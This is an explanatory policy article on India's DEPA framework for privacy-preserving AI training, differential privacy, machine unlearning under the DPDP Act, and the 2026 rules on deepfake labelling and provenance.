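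The clean room hides the records during training, but the model itself comes out, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Attackers have extracted names and telephone numbers from language models by prompting them in unusual ways. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any result can reveal about one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

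Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is about 2.72 at ε = 1 and about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, where any result is almost as likely with the person's data as without it.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who have tuberculosis, and the true number is 100. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one. The hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise x from a Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|). The probability curve for the published number then peaks at 100 and falls away equally on both sides. If the true count were 99, the curve would move one place to the left, and its height at any point would change by a factor of at most e^ε, which the definition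 allows.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 1 patient | 10 patients |
| Range containing 95 per cent of published counts | 97 to 103 | 70 to 130 |
| Highest confidence that an observer who started at 50 per cent can reach that a given patient is in the count | 73 per cent | 52 per cent |

Making ε ten times smaller makes the noise ten times larger, whatever the number of patients. If a village clinic had 12 tuberculosis patients and ε were 0.1, the published figure would be zero or negative about 15 per cent of the time.

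Repeated queries weaken the protection, because someone who asks for the same count many times can average out the noise. Under the simplest accounting rule, ten counts at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1. Subramanian and Galada describe the limit on this total as a privacy budget, and once a developer has used it up, the system should refuse further queries or training.

Training works on the same principle. A model learns by making many small adjustments in response to its errors. The software limits how much any one record can change the model in a single adjustment, adds noise to the combined change from each batch of records, and tracks how much of the privacy budget has been used.

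The COVID demonstration limits ε to 1, which is fairly strict, but sets δ to 0.01, which is very loose. In practical training systems, engineers add δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. With the demonstration's configured sample size of 60,000, a procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in a hundred would satisfy δ = 0.01 and expose about 600 people. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records, which here is about 0.000017. A real project could choose a better δ, but a hospital whose contract promises "differential privacy" without giving ε and δ cannot tell how strong the protection is.

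### The other tools, and what they cost

**Confidential computing** is the technology behind the clean room. A processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps its contents encrypted in memory so that the rest of the machine cannot read them. The loss of performance is now fairly small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Llama 2 language models inside such environments reduced output by less than 10 per cent on ordinary processors and by 4 to 8 per cent on an Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI. These figures are for running finished models, and training across many chips may slow down more.

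Clean rooms protect data less completely than DEPA's designers suggest. Subramanian and Galada compare a clean room to a locked laboratory that not even its operator can see into. *TEE.fail* (2025), by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD environments, in some cases including the keys used for attestation, which could allow a fake clean room to pass as genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but a dishonest data-centre employee might have. The COVID demonstration uses AMD's technology. It also depends on Microsoft, an American company, for cloud storage, key vaults and attestation, although iSPIRT promotes the project partly as a route to "data sovereignty". iSPIRT says that support for other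 clouds will follow.

**Homomorphic encryption** would remove the need to trust the chip. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. For example, a computer can add encrypted versions of 3 and 4 to get a result that decrypts to 7, without ever holding any of the three numbers in unencrypted form. The white paper lists the method among its privacy tools, but iSPIRT's training code decrypts the data inside the clean room instead, probably mainly because homomorphic encryption is slow. Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, needed ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on a passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Without encryption, the same job takes a fraction of a second. Training requires far more computation than a single run, so homomorphic encryption suits small calculations,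 such as adding up totals from several banks.

**Synthetic data** consists of artificial records with statistical patterns similar to those of real ones. A hospital might train a generator on its patients' records and give developers a million invented records instead. But the generator can reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested several generators in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022) and found that synthetic data either failed to prevent privacy attacks or lost much of its usefulness. Training the generator with differential privacy gives a firm privacy guarantee but adds the same noise as before.

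**Differential privacy** is the tool with the largest known loss of accuracy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. By Google's account, it performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size from roughly five years earlier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored about 26 per cent, against 38 per cent for Google's comparable model without the protection. Most of the questions have four options, so 26 per cent is barely better than guessing. The privacy guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so a person who appeared in many passages had weaker protection than ε = 2. The loss of accuracy should be smaller for the kind of model in iSPIRT's demonstrations, which has a narrow task and learns from tables or scans.

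### The 2026 handbook

At a roundtable in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026, Krishnan of MeitY released the *DEPA for AI Training Handbook*. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) gives the same date, but Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) gives 30 October. MeitY prepared the handbook with iSPIRT, which had also conceived the architecture and written the demonstration code.

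According to Business Standard, the handbook describes a "Data Deadlock" in which hospitals, banks and public agencies hold valuable records but do not share them. They fear privacy breaches and commercial harm, lack a framework they trust, and often find that the costs exceed the benefits. The handbook proposes a solution with four technical parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure data environments and differential privacy. It estimates that DEPA could unlock $500 billion of AI-driven value for India's economy by 2030. It also links DEPA to a ₹20–25 trillion shortage of credit for small businesses, which lenders might reduce if they had better data for judging risk. Both figures describe the size of the opportunity and are a poor guide to how much of it DEPA would achieve.

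Using DEPA is voluntary. The DPDP Act does not oblige anyone to train models this way, and an iSPIRT post responding to criticism calls the handbook "explicitly a draft for discussion". Providers will probably need a financial reason to join. The handbook's main proposal for giving them one is the "Data Collaborative", an organisation that would recruit data providers, prepare their datasets, arrange contracts, collect payments from developers and pass on a share. Subramanian and Galada expect most of these organisations to be competing for-profit companies. This could spare a small hospital from hiring its own engineers. A Data Collaborative would also be accountable for keeping each project within the rules, but it would earn money from projects that go ahead, so someone else would have to check its work. The designers assign that job to a self-regulatory organisation, supported by light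 audits.

Shekhar argues that shared infrastructure would help start-ups compete with large technology companies, which can already afford lawyers, secure servers and private data deals. Critics have replied that little of this is new, pointing to Findata, the Finnish health-data authority, and the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service. In its response, iSPIRT accepts that the components are old but says a common system is valuable for organisations that cannot pool their data in one place. A researcher might, for example, want to combine insurance claims, crop yields and weather records that belong to different owners. iSPIRT also cites a brain-tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements. A standard contract could save much of that time. At the launch, iSPIRT's Sharad Sharma compared DEPA to the payments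 system UPI, but UPI became valuable because nearly every bank joined it, and DEPA has yet to attract its first hospitals.

There is still little evidence from practice. iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the page that hosts the code, warns that the software is unfinished and "should not be used in production". It offers demonstrations on COVID prediction, brain scans and credit risk, and two on standard collections of test images that involve no personal data. These show that the parts work together, but not whether a real hospital's lawyers would sign the contract or whether the resulting model would be good enough for doctors to use.

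The first production deployment that iSPIRT has reported uses a related system, DEPA Private Inferencing, which applies a finished program to one customer's data at a time. A financial technology company uses it to check whether a customer already has an account at a large commercial bank. The company sends encrypted details, such as a telephone number, to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list, and gets back yes or no. In its first two weeks the system answered more than two million queries, 99 per cent of them in under a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms are fast enough for everyday banking, but the task is a simple lookup that involves neither training nor the noise that reduces accuracy.

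iSPIRT's volunteers are frank about why a bank would want this. Once the DPDP Act's main duties apply, a bank that sees a customer's details must manage her consent and the later handling of her data. They reason that a bank with no technical means of reading the details escapes most of that burden. The Data Protection Board may or may not agree. In any case, the answer "yes, she banks here" is itself a fact about her, and encrypting the question does nothing to protect it.

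### Consent, scraped data and small groups

DEPA's designers and its critics largely agree that consent often means little. People click through long terms they have not read, and a patient asked to approve "AI training" can hardly know what the model will do. The critics worry that the handbook serves institutions and model builders and neglects the people whose data they use. iSPIRT responds that relying on consent can itself do harm. It cites a Canadian national stroke registry that required hospitals to get each patient's permission. Among patients who gave it, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who did not. A model trained only on the first group would have badly underestimated how dangerous a stroke is.

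The Canadian figures are a strong argument against requiring every patient to opt in, but a weaker one for not asking patients at all. A hospital could tell patients about a training project and let them opt out. This would probably keep most of the severe cases in the data, since very ill patients seldom fill in opt-in or opt-out forms. Patients' representatives could also vote on which projects a Data Collaborative accepts. iSPIRT hopes that these organisations will bargain with AI companies on behalf of individuals, but a for-profit company paid by developers is an odd choice for that role unless those individuals have some control over it.

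The law is less settled than DEPA's designers sometimes imply. Subramanian and Galada write that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing because no third party receives the raw data. In their example, three drug companies jointly train a model on data from clinical trials whose patients agreed to share it only with the company running their trial. Under the DPDP Act, using personal data counts as processing it, even inside a clean room, so the companies would still need a legal basis for the new purpose unless the records no longer identify anyone. The later iSPIRT response is more careful and says that developers must still obtain consent where the law requires it. A Data Protection Board ruling on a case like this would help DEPA more than another demonstration.

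DEPA does not constrain developers who don't use it, and most large language models learn from text that companies have scraped from the web. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. India's DPDP Act is more permissive in one respect, because it has an exemption for public data, which the International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* describes as unusual among privacy laws. A foreign company can therefore train on much of what Indians have posted about themselves without using DEPA. Sharma, in his account of the AI Chain, concedes that companies outside the chain "can ignore the guardrails".

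This limits what DEPA can do for privacy across the AI industry, but it matters less to the handbook's main purpose, because DEPA is meant to make available hospital files and bank records that scrapers normally cannot reach. Whether a patient gains or loses privacy depends on what would have happened to her records otherwise. A clean room is a clear improvement if the hospital would have sold or lent them to a developer. But if the hospital would have kept them to itself, DEPA adds a risk, though perhaps a small one, in return for a model that may benefit other patients. DEPA's designers usually compare it with selling or lending the data, but the "Data Deadlock" they describe suggests that institutions more often keep it to themselves.

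Differential privacy also does not prevent harm from accurate facts about a group. If a credit model learns that borrowers from one district repay less often, a lender can refuse everyone who lives there, including people whose records were never in the training data. Differential privacy has still worked as intended, since no individual's record had much effect on the model. Lending rules are needed to prevent such refusals.

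Differential privacy can also reduce a model's accuracy more for small groups than for others. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to classify people's gender from photographs. Adding differential privacy reduced its accuracy more for Black faces than for white ones, which widened an existing gap. A model makes larger errors on kinds of record it has seldom seen, so those records would normally change it most during training. Differential privacy caps each record's influence, which shrinks these corrections, and the noise added to protect privacy obscures much of what remains.

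This complicates iSPIRT's argument about consent. iSPIRT warns that an opt-in rule could leave India's poorest citizens out of national models for cancer and tuberculosis, but a strict privacy setting could also keep a model from learning much about a small tribal community, even if all its records are in the dataset. Raising ε for everyone would help the model learn about that community but would expose its members more, and they may be the easiest people to identify. Collecting more records from the group is better where possible.

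At the least, somebody should measure the gap in the model's performance between groups before a hospital uses it. The clean room could serve as the trusted third party that Veale and Binns proposed, so that the developer doesn't see patients' caste, tribe or language. The contract could block the release of a model that performs too badly for any group. The COVID demonstration's configuration lists accuracy, precision and recall as performance measures, but doesn't break them down by group.

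## Removing a person's data from a trained model

DEPA controls which records go into a training run. If a patient withdraws her consent a year later, the hospital can delete her file, but the model has already learned from it. The white paper's remedy is machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Vision IAS lists it among the paper's "technological enablers", as a way to carry out the right to erasure. Unlearning is a good test of the techno-legal idea because Parliament has already enacted the right and computer scientists have worked on the tool for more than a decade.

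### The right to erasure in the DPDP Act

Section 12 of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) lets a person ask a company to erase personal data that she agreed to let it use or supplied voluntarily. The company must comply unless it still needs the data for the purpose she agreed to or another law requires it to keep the data. Under section 8, the company must also erase the data when she withdraws her consent, unless a law requires it to keep the data. Someone whose data trained a model therefore has a stronger claim to erasure if she withdraws consent. Both sections take effect on 13 May 2027, and the Data Protection Board will be able to fine a company up to ₹500 million for a significant breach.

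The Act's exceptions are wide. It exempts data that people have made public themselves. It also exempts research and statistics that do not lead to decisions about particular people, if the researchers follow government standards. State bodies have no duty to erase data under either section, so neither would help a family that Samagra Vedika wrongly profiled. The central government may also exempt start-ups from the duty in section 8 and, for the Act's first five years, any company from any provision.

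The International Bar Association notes that the unlearning problem arises under the Act only for data that a company processes on the basis of consent. Suppose a neighbour posts a woman's address on a forum and an AI developer scrapes it. Because she never consented, section 12 gives her no right to have the address erased. She would have to complain to the Board that the developer had no legal basis for using it, and hope that the Board ordered deletion.

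Nobody has settled whether the right applies to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The Act does not mention them. Vaishnaw told Parliament in December 2025 that the Act covers AI models and that "the right to forget will have to be done", according to Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025). His statement leaves open whether a company can comply by deleting the data only from its database.

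Developers have a reasonable argument that they can keep a trained model unchanged after someone withdraws consent. Under Section 6 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and that includes training that has already happened. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends privacy teams' current practice in *Why erasure requests don’t require model retraining*. They delete the source data, keep the person out of future training and leave existing models alone. Kota accepts that no enforcement case has tested this position. Indian industry experts interviewed for *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* (Kawale and Aryan, 2025) took a similar view.

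But the Act also requires the company to stop processing her data within a reasonable time, and it defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual. If a chatbot gives out her telephone number whenever someone types her name, the company is still processing her data. The argument is much weaker for a credit model in which her loan was one record among a million. The Board could sensibly base the distinction on whether people can get her data out of the model.

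European regulators have gone further, in two documents that do not bind India. The European Data Protection Board's expert report *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025) treats erasure as deleting both the training data and its influence on the model. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, cites a December 2024 opinion in which the board said that authorities might order a company to erase a whole dataset, or the model itself, if partial deletion was not feasible.

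### What the model keeps

A simple model shows why deleting the record is not enough. Suppose a company has three employees, who earn ₹10,000, ₹20,000 and ₹60,000 a month, and its model predicts the average, ₹30,000. If the company deletes the highest earner's record, the model still predicts ₹30,000, although the remaining two salaries average ₹15,000. Anyone who knows those two salaries can also work out the deleted one, because 3 × 30,000 − 10,000 − 20,000 = 60,000.

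In this case a programmer could subtract her salary from the total and divide by two. A neural network has no such shortcut, because each small adjustment during training depends on the ones before it. Her record therefore affects its own adjustment and every later one, and its influence is mixed with everyone else's across all the weights.

An engineer also has to find out what the model has memorised about the person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a test that takes a fact about someone, such as their birthplace, and checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones when the question is worded in different ways. Staufer ran the test for 200 people on 15 language models. Larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people who were prominent on the web. Most people who ask for erasure will be less prominent,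 so there will be less to remove, but it will be harder to find.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the result is as though the developer had never used the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, R the records to remove and U the unlearning procedure. Then, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, R) in S] = Pr[A(D without R) in S]

The definition compares probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two probabilities be close. A strict version requires them to be within a factor of e^ε of each other, as differential privacy does. Most methods for language models have no such guarantee, and their designers test whether the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

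Retraining from scratch without a person's data removes its influence exactly, but takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes an exact method that needs less, by training a model in separate parts, or "shards". A hospital group with a million patient records could use it as follows.

1. The developer divides the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and notes where each one went.
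2. The developer trains a separate sub-model on each shard.
3. To make a prediction, the software runs all 20 sub-models and takes the most common answer.
4. When a patient asks for erasure, the developer deletes her record and retrains one sub-model on the other 49,999 records in its shard.

The other 19 sub-models were not trained on her record, so they can stay as they are. The deletion takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. The developer can reduce this further by feeding in each shard as ten slices and saving a copy of the sub-model before each slice. Retraining can then restart from the copy saved just before the slice with her record. On average it repeats 5.5 of the ten slices, which is just under 3 per cent of the work of full retraining.

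Sharding makes the model less accurate, because each sub-model trains on a twentieth of the data. That may not matter for a common disease. But if 200 of the million patients have a rare one, each sub-model trains on about ten cases, and combining their votes only partly makes up for it. Running 20 sub-models also takes about 20 times as much computation as running one of the same size, which makes sharding a poor fit for large language models.

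The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If the developer handles *k* requests at once, from patients scattered at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*)

A single deletion request requires retraining on one shard of the data, ten requests on eight shards, and sixty requests on 19. In Bourtoule and colleagues' own tests, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. A company that receives thousands of requests a month might as well retrain the whole model on a schedule.

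### Tests on language models

Developers of language models therefore rely mostly on approximate methods. A common one runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, changing the weights to make the model less likely to produce it. Developers also continue ordinary training on other text at the same time to protect the model's general abilities.

Researchers often measure the result with TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. A model can know about these authors only from the benchmark, so researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the ones to be forgotten. A method passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' answers. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a pass covers only the questions in the test, and that the same information may be accessible in some other way. *Can LLMs Truly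 Forget?* (2026) includes questions in several languages for this reason. Any Indian test should do the same, because a model that does not reveal an address in English might reveal it in Hindi.

Compression can also bring the information back. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it will run on cheaper machines. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but four at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After compression to 4 bits, they had 83 per cent of that knowledge.

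This happens because unlearning changes each weight so little. Compressing a model to four bits rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, even a large unlearning step changes a weight by about 0.000001, while the levels are about 0.00084 apart. Almost every weight therefore rounds to the value it would have had without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) directly measured the overlap between the compressed weights with and without unlearning and found that it exceeded 99.9 per cent.

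Some methods survive compression, but mostly because they remove very little. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports 94 experiments with existing methods. Those that survived compression reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points on four-option questions about the material to be forgotten. A model that had answered 60 per cent correctly would still get about 58 per cent right.

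In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a similar Llama model with three benchmarks. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but at 4 bits forgotten content came back. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Both *DurableUn* and *QUAIL* propose new methods that take rounding into account during unlearning, which may well help. Until they do, a regulator should at least require developers to test the compressed version that people will use.

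*MUSE* (2024), by Shi and colleagues, tested eight data-removal methods on models with seven billion parameters and found that they often damaged general performance and handled successive deletions poorly. A company subject to the DPDP Act would receive deletion requests repeatedly.

India is funding some research of its own. In October 2024 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, selected eight projects on responsible AI (News On AIR, 2024). One, at IIT Jodhpur, is to develop a method for targeted unlearning in open-source generative models with little loss of performance, according to the Press Information Bureau. The five projects selected in a second round a year later dealt with other subjects, including deepfake detection and bias audits (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Open models are a sensible target for unlearning because Indian start-ups build on them. But a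 developer who releases a corrected version cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What a regulator could accept as proof

The Data Protection Board will have a civil court's power to demand documents and inspect data, but it could learn little from a model's weights about whether a company had removed someone's data. Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with and without a given record can lead to practically the same weights. An auditor therefore has to check how the company produced the model.

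| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion logs | The company removed the record from storage and from future training | Existing models still carry its influence |
| Records of retraining, in full or by shard | The new model did not use the record | The auditor has to trust the logs |
| Attempts to extract the data | Particular attacks fail | A different attack may succeed |
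| Cryptographic proof | A specified training run left out a specified record | High cost; misses altered copies |

The cryptographic option comes from an essay by two students at National Law University Delhi, published by SCC Online. Before training, the company would compute a "hash", a short digital fingerprint, of every record. It would combine these into one fingerprint for the whole dataset and deposit that with a regulator. After deleting a record, it would retrain the model and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the new dataset lacks the record and that the company trained the model on that dataset. Such a proof lets a checker verify both claims without learning anything else about the data or the model.

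The students acknowledge that such a proof often takes several times as much computation as the training, and that researchers have tried the technique only on fairly small models. The proof could also remain valid while a second copy of the record, with the surname spelled differently, stayed in the dataset, because changing one letter of a record changes its hash completely. Names and addresses are inconsistent in Telangana's databases, which suggests that this would happen often.

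For a small model trained on medical or financial records, the Board could reasonably require retraining at fixed intervals and have an auditor check the logs. For a large language model, it could accept the practice that Kota describes if the company also blocked the person's details from the model's output immediately and committed to a date for withdrawing the old model. Without such a date, the person's data could remain in use indefinitely. The AI Safety Institute might set the extraction tests.

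The Board may not be ready for this kind of work. When applications from consent managers opened on 13 November 2026, Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, questioned whether the Board was prepared to handle even those. The Act requires at least one Board member to be an expert in law, but does not require any to know how to audit a machine-learning model.

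## Labelling and tracing deepfakes

DEPA is voluntary, but the government has made some technical controls compulsory for deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, recordings and videos made with AI). Since 20 February 2026, it has required large social media platforms and companies that provide AI tools to label synthetic media. The companies that provide the tools must also attach a technical record of the media's origin. This is the clearest case so far of a techno-legal measure that binds companies.

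The white paper starts from the premise that removing deepfakes is not enough, because people can generate and copy them faster than platforms can take them down. According to DT Next, it warns that deepfake abuse could continue to evade accountability without enforceable provenance, persistent identifiers and coordinated incident reporting. Provenance here means verifiable information about where a file came from and how someone made or changed it. AMLEGALS reports that the white paper suggests using cryptographic metadata for this. MeitY issued the binding rules separately, publishing a draft in October 2025 and the final version on 10 February 2026, 18 days after the white paper appeared.

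### Signed provenance

The main standard for cryptographic metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Some cameras support the standard.

1. The camera computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the time and the type of device.
3. It signs the record with a private key stored inside the camera.
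4. It attaches the signed record to the picture, along with a certificate that identifies the signer and contains a matching public key.
5. A reader's software computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers.

Let F be the picture the reader receives, R the record, s the signature and H the hash function. The software accepts the picture if the issuer is trusted and

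Verify(public key, R, s) = true and H(F) = the hash stored in R

If someone adds a body to the floodwater, the image's hash no longer matches the one in the record. If they also replace the hash in the record, the signature fails, and they cannot make a new one without the photographer's private key. An AI image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a record stating that the picture is synthetic.

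A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The scene may still be fake, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen. The signing equipment can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign an image that the camera had not captured.

A missing provenance record shows very little, because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and most cameras and phones have never attached one. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* says that provenance tools cannot directly prove whether an image without a record is real, and that "no technology reliably can". It predicts that unsigned material will attract more suspicion once cameras and microphones routinely sign what they record. That seems right, but it could take many years in India, where people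 keep cheap phones for a long time.

Ordinary handling also breaks the link between a file and its record. Platforms usually re-encode a video on upload, compressing it into several sizes for different connections. Each version is a new file with a new hash. The platform can choose to check the original record first and then sign the new versions itself. SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline* describes the other option, soft binding, which uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to connect the re-encoded file to its record.

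### Watermarks

A watermark of this kind is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound, too faint for people to notice. Suppose an image generator hides 100 secret bits by slightly changing the brightness of different areas. A detector reads 100 bits back and counts how many match. In an ordinary photograph, about 50 would match by chance. If the detector requires at least 75 matches, the chance that it mistakes an ordinary photograph for a marked one is about one in 3.5 million. If compression then flips ten of the bits in a marked image, 90 still match, so the detector easily finds the watermark.

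Removing the watermark means flipping more than 25 bits without visibly spoiling the picture, which AI has made easier. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to watermarked images and used a generative model to reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99 per cent of the watermarks made with one well-known method. Watermarks can also be forged, so a politician could discredit a genuine recording by circulating a copy with an AI company's watermark in it.

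A detector has to be set up to look for a specific watermark pattern. Google's detector finds Google's watermark, so a platform that wants to catch the output of 30 generators may need 30 detectors. If the user of an open model has switched watermarking off, no detector will find a watermark in its output.

### The rules in force since February 2026

The government added the new duties to the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which set out what an intermediary must do to keep its protection from liability under section 79. These duties apply to "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, which draws on MeitY's explanations, describes this as audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true" and depicts a person or event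 in a way that people are likely to take for the real thing.

Even an insulting cartoon of a minister therefore falls outside the definition, as does text. A fake written statement in a minister's name needs no label under these rules, although the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of Parliament in August 2026 that the government was conscious of the threat from "synthetic audio, video and text" (Prokerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes*, 2026).

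The exclusions, which Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* sets out, cover three sorts of honest work:

- **Routine editing**, such as colour correction or noise reduction, if it does not change the meaning.
- **Documents and teaching materials** with illustrative or hypothetical content, if they do not amount to false records.
- **Accessibility and clarity**, including translation and description, if the material part of the original stays the same.

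MeitY confirmed these exemptions in an FAQ the day after issuing the rules, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*. Some cases remain hard, such as a speech dubbed into Tamil in a clone of the speaker's voice. The dubbed speech is a translation, but the speaker never said those words.

Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful material, including sexual images made without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. They must label the rest visibly or audibly and include provenance metadata in the file, according to CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026). Where technically feasible, the metadata should include a unique identifier pointing to the tool. LatestLaws notes that companies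 must also ensure that nobody removes or suppresses these disclosures.

Before publishing an upload, platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled or unlawful synthetic media counts as having failed its duties and may lose its protection under section 79. Every intermediary must also remind its users of the rules at least once every three months (SCC Online, 2026).

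The amendments also shortened the time allowed for removing unlawful material. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that the new limits apply to all content, whether or not AI was involved.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
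| Certain other requests to remove unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Companies had ten days to prepare for the rules. The ministry was also in a hurry. The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) shows that six days after the rules took effect, the ministry had to correct a passage that cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code. Software written directly from the first text would have repeated the mistake.

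### A fake video of the finance minister

Fraudsters have repeatedly used deepfakes of India's finance minister to steal money, according to *AI Content regulation in India*, an article sceptical of labelling. Suppose a fraudster wants a video of her recommending a bogus investment scheme that promises to double savings in a month.

A commercial video service that follows the rules should refuse to generate the video, because it would deceptively depict a real person. If the service's filter fails, it should still add a visible label, metadata and an identifier, which would help the police find the account. A careful fraudster avoids these safeguards by running an open model on his own computer. He is not an intermediary, so the duties to label and embed metadata do not apply to him, although the fraud is still a crime.

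When he uploads the video, the platform asks whether it is synthetic. He answers no, and the platform must then check. It finds no signed record and no watermark, which is also true of nearly every genuine video, so it has to rely on software that looks for visual or audible signs of AI. A hypothetical platform might receive a million videos a day, of which 10,000 are undeclared synthetic ones. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 9,000 synthetic videos and 19,800 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged videos would be genuine. The platform can make the detector more lenient to reduce false flags, but it will then miss more fakes.

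If the fraudster had used a commercial service, re-encoding and copying would probably have removed the signed record. The platform compresses the video, a viewer records it from her screen, and someone crops out the corner with the label and forwards the clip to a family group on an encrypted messaging service. The messaging company cannot check the file on its servers because it cannot read it. A watermark might survive all of this, but only a platform with the right detector would find it.

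If the minister's office complains about the impersonation, the platform has two hours to act. If an authorised official sends a reasoned notice, or a court makes an order, it has three. A complaint from a viewer who has lost her savings would probably fall under the 36-hour limit, because the two-hour limit is for complaints by or on behalf of the person in the video.

The time limit runs from the complaint or notice, not from the upload. If the official's notice arrives ten hours after the upload, the video can now stay up for 13 hours, compared with 46 under the old limit. This is a large improvement, but the fraudster may have collected most of the money before anyone complained.

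The platform takes the video down, can close the account, and must preserve the logs for investigators. Copies on other platforms need separate notices. A platform can also look for copies without waiting for a notice by comparing fingerprints that stay similar when a video is compressed or slightly cropped. This works without provenance data and is probably the most useful technical control in this case.

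The labelling duties therefore bind people who use mainstream tools and tell the truth, and fraudsters do neither. *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), a discussion paper by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, sorts deepfakes into those that "demean, defraud and disinform". Labels may help more with the last group, such as a fake scene of a riot that people share without knowing it is AI-generated. They do little for a woman in a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated whether or not the video is labelled, so the two-hour limit matters far more to her.

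### How often labels reach the viewer

Two tests from October 2025 suggest that platforms were not ready for these duties. The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content across several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them.

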